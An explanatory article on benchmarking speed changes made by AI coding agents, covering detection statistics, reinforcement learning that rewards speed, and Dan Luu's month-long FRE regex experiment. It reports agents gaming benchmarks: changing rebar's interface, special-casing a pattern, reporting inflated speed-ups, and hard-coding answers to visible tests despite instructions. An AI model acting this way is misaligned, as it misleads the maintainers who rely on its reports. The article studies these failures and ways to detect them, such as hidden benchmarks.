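Suppose a study runs n routines once with a new tool and once without. Let σ be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the speed-up ratio between identical runs. The smallest average effect that the study has an 80% chance of detecting is:

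**exp(2.8 × √2 × σ / √n)**

With 40 routines, the smallest detectable change is a factor of 1.3 for OSS-120B (σ = 0.41) and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B (σ = 1.09). Detecting a 10% improvement in Qwen3.8-27B's code would take about 2,050 routines. Pooling several comparisons helps, but the even split between faster and slower routines in *Omokage* could still hide a modest benefit.

### Rewarding speed in training

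Models learn to write code partly by imitating people, who often don't measure either. Qi and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which about a third of performance reports for Firefox and Chrome included a measurement. In a 2013 study, developers found performance bugs far more often by reading code than by profiling.

Further training does not usually reward a model for measuring performance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many programs, a system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score usually depends on whether the program passes its tests, so a fast program and a slow one that both pass earn the same reward.

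In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that adding speed to that score barely worked at first. At Meta and the French research institute Inria, they trained models on programming-contest problems and measured the share of answers that were correct and at least as fast as the median human solution. Rewarding shorter running times on the original problems raised that share by at most 5%.

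The reward was largely noise because the timing measurements were unreliable. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could change which program appeared faster. When the researchers timed unchanged programs on the machines that were also training the model, a program's rank among human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average.

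They wrote tests with larger inputs and moved the timing to separate machines. Rewarding raw running time then raised the share by 15%, but made correct answers 2% to 4% less common. The best methods gave incorrect programs no credit for speed and used measures such as rank against human solutions. With these methods and a more stable training procedure, the share rose from 18.0% to 31.3% for a small model and from 30.7% to 50.4% for a larger one, with no loss of correctness.

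Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, used a different reward. Let T_b be the running time of a simple baseline program, T_r that of an expert's program and T_c that of the model's. A correct program scores mainly by the share of the gap that it closes:

**(T_b − T_c) / (T_b − T_r), held between 0 and 1**

If the three times are 10, 2 and 4 seconds, the program closes 6 seconds of the 8-second gap and scores 0.75. Incorrect programs get a little credit for partial progress, such as compiling, but always score lower than correct ones.

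After training, Qwen3-32B solved 54.6% of the test tasks correctly, up from 11.1%. The average share of the gap closed, counting failures as zero, rose from 8.1% to 38.6%. Most of that rise comes from correctness, since the average share closed per correct program was about 73% before training and 71% after (the second measure divided by the first). The headline figure therefore reflects correctness as well as speed, though the model may still have learned something about speed, since it probably solved harder tasks after training.

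These results fit the idea that agents neglect speed because their training did not reward it. They are weaker evidence that rewarding speed would make agents measure it. In the experiments by Chambon and colleagues, the model writes each program in one go and never runs it, so it can learn which code tends to be fast but not when to use a benchmark. A more direct test would be to train an agent that can run its code and reward it for the measured speed of its final change.

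### A worked requirement

An instruction to "benchmark the change" leaves the agent free to choose an easy workload or report a gain too small to matter. A maintainer can settle those choices beforehand. Suppose an online shop wants its order page to load faster, and its team sets this requirement for any PR:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Metric | Total time to process the workload |
| Workload | 20,000 order-page requests recorded on an ordinary weekday, run against a copy of the database |
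| Baseline | The commit just before the change, built with the same settings and run on the same machine |
| Repetitions | 30 runs each of base and head after warm-up, in the order base, head, head, base, and 30 more of base as a control |
| Smallest gain that counts | The whole 95% interval for the speed-up ratio lies above 1.05 |
| Other resources | At most 10% more peak memory and no more database queries |
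| Behaviour | Identical pages and a passing test suite |

The smallest gain the benchmark must detect determines how many runs it needs. If single runs typically vary by 3%, comparing the medians of 30 runs per version gives an interval of about 2% on either side of the ratio. With three runs per version, the interval would be nearly 6% on either side, too wide to confirm most gains near the 5% limit. At 40 seconds per run, all 90 runs take an hour.

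An agent then proposes a cache for product details and writes that the page is "twice as fast". The control runs give a ratio of 1.00, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.02, so the setup is sound. The median time falls from 40.0 to 35.7 seconds, a ratio of 1.12 with an interval of 1.10 to 1.14. The program sends fewer queries and the pages are identical. But peak memory rises 30%, from 400 to 520 megabytes, so the team rejects the change.

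The agent limits the cache to the 5,000 most recently used products and runs everything again. The median time is now 36.7 seconds, a ratio of 1.09 with an interval of 1.07 to 1.11. Peak memory is 428 megabytes, 7% above base. This version meets every condition. Before accepting it, the team runs both versions on requests from another day, which the agent has not seen, in case the cache helps only with the first recording. The ratio there is 1.08, with an interval of 1.06 to 1.10. The team merges the PR and changes "twice as fast" in its description to "about 8% faster".

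## A regex engine tuned for a month against one benchmark suite

In the order-page example, the team accepted the agent's cache only after running it on requests the agent had not seen. The agent that built FRE, a regular-expression engine, worked for a month without such a check. It measured its code constantly and reported that FRE was 1.4 times as fast as one of the fastest engines available. On searches outside the benchmark suite, FRE was about ten times slower, and some searches took too long to finish.

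A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes text. For example, `colou?r` matches both "color" and "colour". A regex engine finds a pattern's matches in a text.

### A month against rebar

Dan Luu, a software engineer who has worked on processors and on Bing's search index, describes the experiment in *The benchmarkpocalypse* (2026). He put an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol in a loop and had it improve FRE against rebar, a public suite of regex benchmarks. The agent had instructions not to overfit, meaning not to make improvements on the benchmarks that don't carry over to other workloads. Luu left it almost unsupervised to see what would happen.

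He compared FRE with Rust's regex engine. Andrew Gallant spent several years rewriting that engine, as he explains in *Regex engine internals as a library*. FRE has no earlier version to compare against, so the speed-up ratio here is the Rust engine's time divided by FRE's. By the agent's figures, the ratio on rebar reached 1 after about two weeks and 1.4 after another two.

To check for overfitting, Luu needed searches that the agent had not tuned for. The first regex benchmarks he found were already part of rebar, so he used the ones for ripgrep, a program that searches files for a pattern. The table follows FRE through this check and several later ones:

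| Stage | Workload | Ratio to the Rust engine |
|---|---|---|
| After a month, agent's figure | rebar | 1.4 |
| After a month | ripgrep searches that finished | about 0.10 |
| After Luu told the agent about a hidden benchmark | ripgrep, all | 0.42 |
| Same stage | ripgrep, searches that matter most | 0.25 |
| After Luu corrected the way rebar was run | rebar | 0.67 |
| After a few more hours of tuning, agent's figure | rebar | 1.28 |
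| After Luu removed more shortcuts | rebar | 0.71 |
| After another night of tuning, unchecked | rebar | 1.5 |

Each time Luu checked a ratio above 1, it fell below 1. The first correction came after about a minute of looking, when Luu found that the agent had changed the interface through which rebar calls an engine. The agent was told to run the benchmarks as rebar does, but its change allowed extra optimisations in FRE. The month-old version's true ratio on rebar is unknown because the agent had kept changing FRE in the meantime.

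The ripgrep searches that never finished had a different fault, which Luu calls an algorithmic blow-up. If the work grows with the square of the text's length, a text 1,000 times as long takes a million times as long to search. Such a search can look fast on a short benchmark text, much as the java-util search performed differently at four keys and at 600.

### A count without a search

The clearest shortcut involved the pattern `(?s)^(.*)$`. Here `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the text, `.*` matches any number of characters, and `(?s)` lets those characters include line breaks. The pattern therefore matches the whole text exactly once, whatever it contains.

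One benchmark was meant to measure how fast an engine gets through text by having it count the matches of a pattern that always matches once. FRE returned the correct count without looking at the text, which cut its time on that benchmark to almost nothing. Few users need to count the matches of such a pattern, and the trick doesn't speed up a search for a name or a date.

In another shortcut, FRE searched many lines at once in a benchmark that was supposed to start a new search for each line. This makes the comparison between engines invalid because it leaves out the overhead of starting each search, although it can be a sensible way to build a search tool.

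A few such shortcuts can have a large effect on the overall score. The agent's figure of 1.4 was a geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios of all n benchmarks and takes the nth root. Suppose a suite has 100 benchmarks, and shortcuts make ten of them 1,000 times as fast while the other 90 stay the same. The geometric mean is then:

**(1,000¹⁰ × 1⁹⁰)^(1/100) = 2**

The engine appears to have doubled in speed, although 90% of the searches take as long as before. The harmonic mean, which GSO uses, would give a speedup of 1.11 times. Neither figure would reveal a slowdown on searches outside the suite. Rebar's documentation calls rebar "a biased barometer" and does not offer a single score for overall speed.

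People overfitted benchmarks long before agents did. Luu recalls that Sun, a computer maker, found a compiler optimisation that made one of the 14 programs in the SPECfp2000 suite 12 times as fast. Because that suite also uses a geometric mean, this one change would raise the overall score by about 19%. Finding such tricks took skilled engineers a lot of time, whereas Luu, who says he knows almost nothing about regex performance, only had to type for a few minutes to direct his agent.

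The instruction not to overfit did so little because the loop keeps whatever raises the score. General improvements and tricks that help only on this suite look the same in the results, so an agent working this way will keep both, and over a month the tricks accumulate. Frequent measurement makes this worse if every measurement uses the same workload.

Some shortcuts are easy to detect without a second suite. If a search has to read all of the text, doubling the text's length should roughly double the search time. If the time stays the same, the engine is probably not reading the text. Changing the pattern slightly, so that it still matches about as often, would expose code that recognises one specific pattern.

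### Telling the agent about a hidden benchmark

A hidden benchmark, or holdout, is a workload that someone uses to judge the agent's work but never shows to the agent. Luu told the agent that one existed and that FRE was doing poorly on it. The ratio on the ripgrep searches then rose from about 0.10 to 0.42. According to Luu, this put FRE level with the second tier of established engines, and on rebar, after the first correction, FRE was about twice as fast as Google's engine RE2.

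On the searches that resemble ordinary use of ripgrep, the ratio was only 0.25. A coding agent had set up these hidden benchmarks too, and Luu thought some of them made little sense, at least when weighted equally. The 0.42 figure therefore overstates how well FRE would perform for most ripgrep users.

The idea came from an earlier experiment by Luu, which tested correctness rather than speed. Agents had to write a version of the document converter Pandoc in various programming languages. They could see one set of tests, and Luu scored their programs on a second, hidden set. Several agents passed every visible test with code that was useless for anything else, in some cases by recognising a test's input and returning the stored answer. Telling them not to cheat did not stop this. When Luu told them about the hidden tests, their scores fell on the visible tests and rose substantially on the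 hidden ones.

The same message helped in two experiments, which is encouraging, but Luu says he hasn't tried enough cases to know whether the effect is general. With FRE, the agent also got more time after it received the message. Giving a second copy of the agent the same extra time without the message would have shown how much of the improvement came from the message.

A hidden benchmark becomes less useful each time someone reports its result to the agent. If the agent learns the score after every change, it can tune for the hidden searches without seeing them. A safer arrangement uses three sets of searches: one for the agent to tune on, one for occasional checks, and one that nobody runs until the end.

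The hidden searches should also come from outside the benchmark suite. If Luu had set aside a random tenth of rebar, the hidden part would have contained the same kinds of pattern and text as the rest, and FRE might have done well on it. The ripgrep searches were different enough to expose the problem, but they weren't fully independent. Gallant maintains rebar, ripgrep and the Rust engine that ripgrep uses, so the searches may favor that engine over FRE.

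### How far to trust the figures

Luu aimed to write the post in half an hour and warns that its numbers are more likely than usual to be wrong. He found a fault after looking at one benchmark for a minute or two and another after looking at a second for a minute, so there are probably more. He reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. The tests ran on one type of ARM processor, which may have favoured FRE because it had special instructions for that processor.

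Ordinary noise can't explain the tenfold slowdown or the searches that never finished. But FRE is a single attempt, so the exact size of the smaller gaps is uncertain, and so is what another month-long run would produce. Results varied between attempts even on a much shorter task in Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), where the older model GPT-5.5 tried 50 times to speed up the same piece of code. The average speed-up ratio was 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.075.

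There seems to be no published replication, although FRE's code is public. The closest comparison is SafeRE, another regex library written by agents. Aftandilian, who divided up the tasks, reviewed the results and corrected the agents' course, estimates that building it by hand would have taken about two engineer-years. SafeRE shows that agents can build a regex library under much closer supervision, but it does not test whether supervision prevents overfitting.

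Luu got better results when he chose the measurements himself. With agents writing the code, he spent about 20 hours of his own time building a program that plays the board game Azul better than the strongest human players. Judging each version by whether it beats the previous ones can be misleading, because a program can gain 1,000 or 2,000 rating points against its earlier versions by learning to beat only its own style of play, without getting any better against people. Agents left to themselves did not set up useful tests, so Luu looked for problems in the data and decided what to measure.

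### Fitting ripgrep to one laptop

In his next post, *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* (2026), Luu argues that overfitting can be useful if the benchmark is the user's actual work. He tried this with ripgrep on his own laptop, where Codex runs it constantly. The slowest 1% of those searches each took almost a minute or more, and the longest took nearly two hours.

FRE has a second mode that translates a pattern into machine code before searching. The translation can take several seconds, but the mode beat the Rust engine on the hidden benchmarks that repeated a search and left out the translation time. Luu had an agent change ripgrep so that it starts searching immediately with its normal engine, translates the pattern on another thread, and switches to the faster machine code when it is ready.

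Whether this pays depends on the length of the search. Let T be the time a search takes with the normal engine, k the translation time and s the speed of the translated code relative to the normal engine. While the translation runs, the search has only a fraction f of its usual threads. If the search is still going after k seconds, its total time is:

**k + (T − fk)/s**

Suppose translation takes 3 seconds, doubles the search speed once it finishes, and uses one of eight threads, so f is 7/8. A 60-second search then takes about 32 seconds. A 2-second search takes 2.3 seconds because it loses a thread to the translation and ends before the translation does. Luu accepts that trade because he minds long searches much more than short ones.

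A few of his own searches, which were long but very simple, ran two to four times as fast. On a representative set of his searches that weren't used for tuning, the gain was about 7%, counting only searches meant to use the new mode. If such searches make up half of all search time, total search time falls by a little over 3%.

The gain was smaller on complex patterns because the Rust engine has clever methods for many of them, while FRE's translated code falls back on simpler ones. If the translated code ran at half the normal speed, the 60-second search would take nearly two minutes. Ripgrep therefore has to predict which patterns will benefit. It can rarely reuse a translation, because about 94% of the patterns in Luu's records occurred only once.

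In a separate test, an agent tuned FRE's ordinary mode on some of Luu's searches and measured it on later ones. After one round of tuning, FRE was 2% faster than standard ripgrep. The same engine had been far slower than Rust's on the ripgrep benchmarks, so this result is better than it looks. But Luu gives no uncertainty interval, and a 2% difference in a compiled program could come from memory layout, as Mytkowicz and colleagues showed. The tuning was still running when he wrote the post.

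### When a narrow fit is a sound choice

The argument for such work is that it takes little of an engineer's time. An engineer usually has to weigh a possible 2% gain against the days needed to write the change and check that it is correct, and most projects rightly leave such gains alone. Luu spent about two minutes starting the test that produced his 2%, so even a gain that small could be worth his time.

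Large companies could already do this. When Luu worked on Bing's index, its code contained several compilers written by one very senior engineer. Some parts of the code needed quick compilation, and others needed fast compiled code. Luu expects agents to make such work practical for much smaller projects. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon, replied that software fitted to a particular workload seems a very likely outcome and has its own risks. Michael Malis, who is rewriting the database Postgres in Rust, suggests looking at each customer's workload and adding optimisations as needed.

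The case for such tuning is strongest when the person who chooses the workload also uses the program. Luu has a month of real searches, gets more every day, and can test each version on searches made after the tuning. He is also the one who suffers if the fit is wrong. None of this was true of rebar. Its patterns came from a public collection, and its score was a poor guide to any one user's needs.

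Even a regex engine that fits its workload well can go out of date. Codex often searches for long lists of function names, and the median pattern in Luu's records has 55 characters. A new version of Codex might search differently, and a new project might contain other kinds of files. Periodically measuring the fitted and standard versions on recent searches would show when the fit has stopped helping.

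An easy optimisation can also distract from a better one. Luu points out that building an index is the obvious way to speed up repeated searches of the same disk, because it would avoid reading most of the files. He recommends starting with simple gains. At work, he once cut a sign-up page from 50 megabytes to 5, and a user test suggested that this raised revenue by about 0.5%.

The same change becomes riskier when a project ships it to everyone. For people who mostly run short searches, the translation would take up a thread and finish too late to help, and on a busy server the extra processor time would slow other programs. A benchmark made from Luu's searches would not measure either effect. Ripgrep's maintainers could leave the new mode off by default and let users with long searches turn it on.
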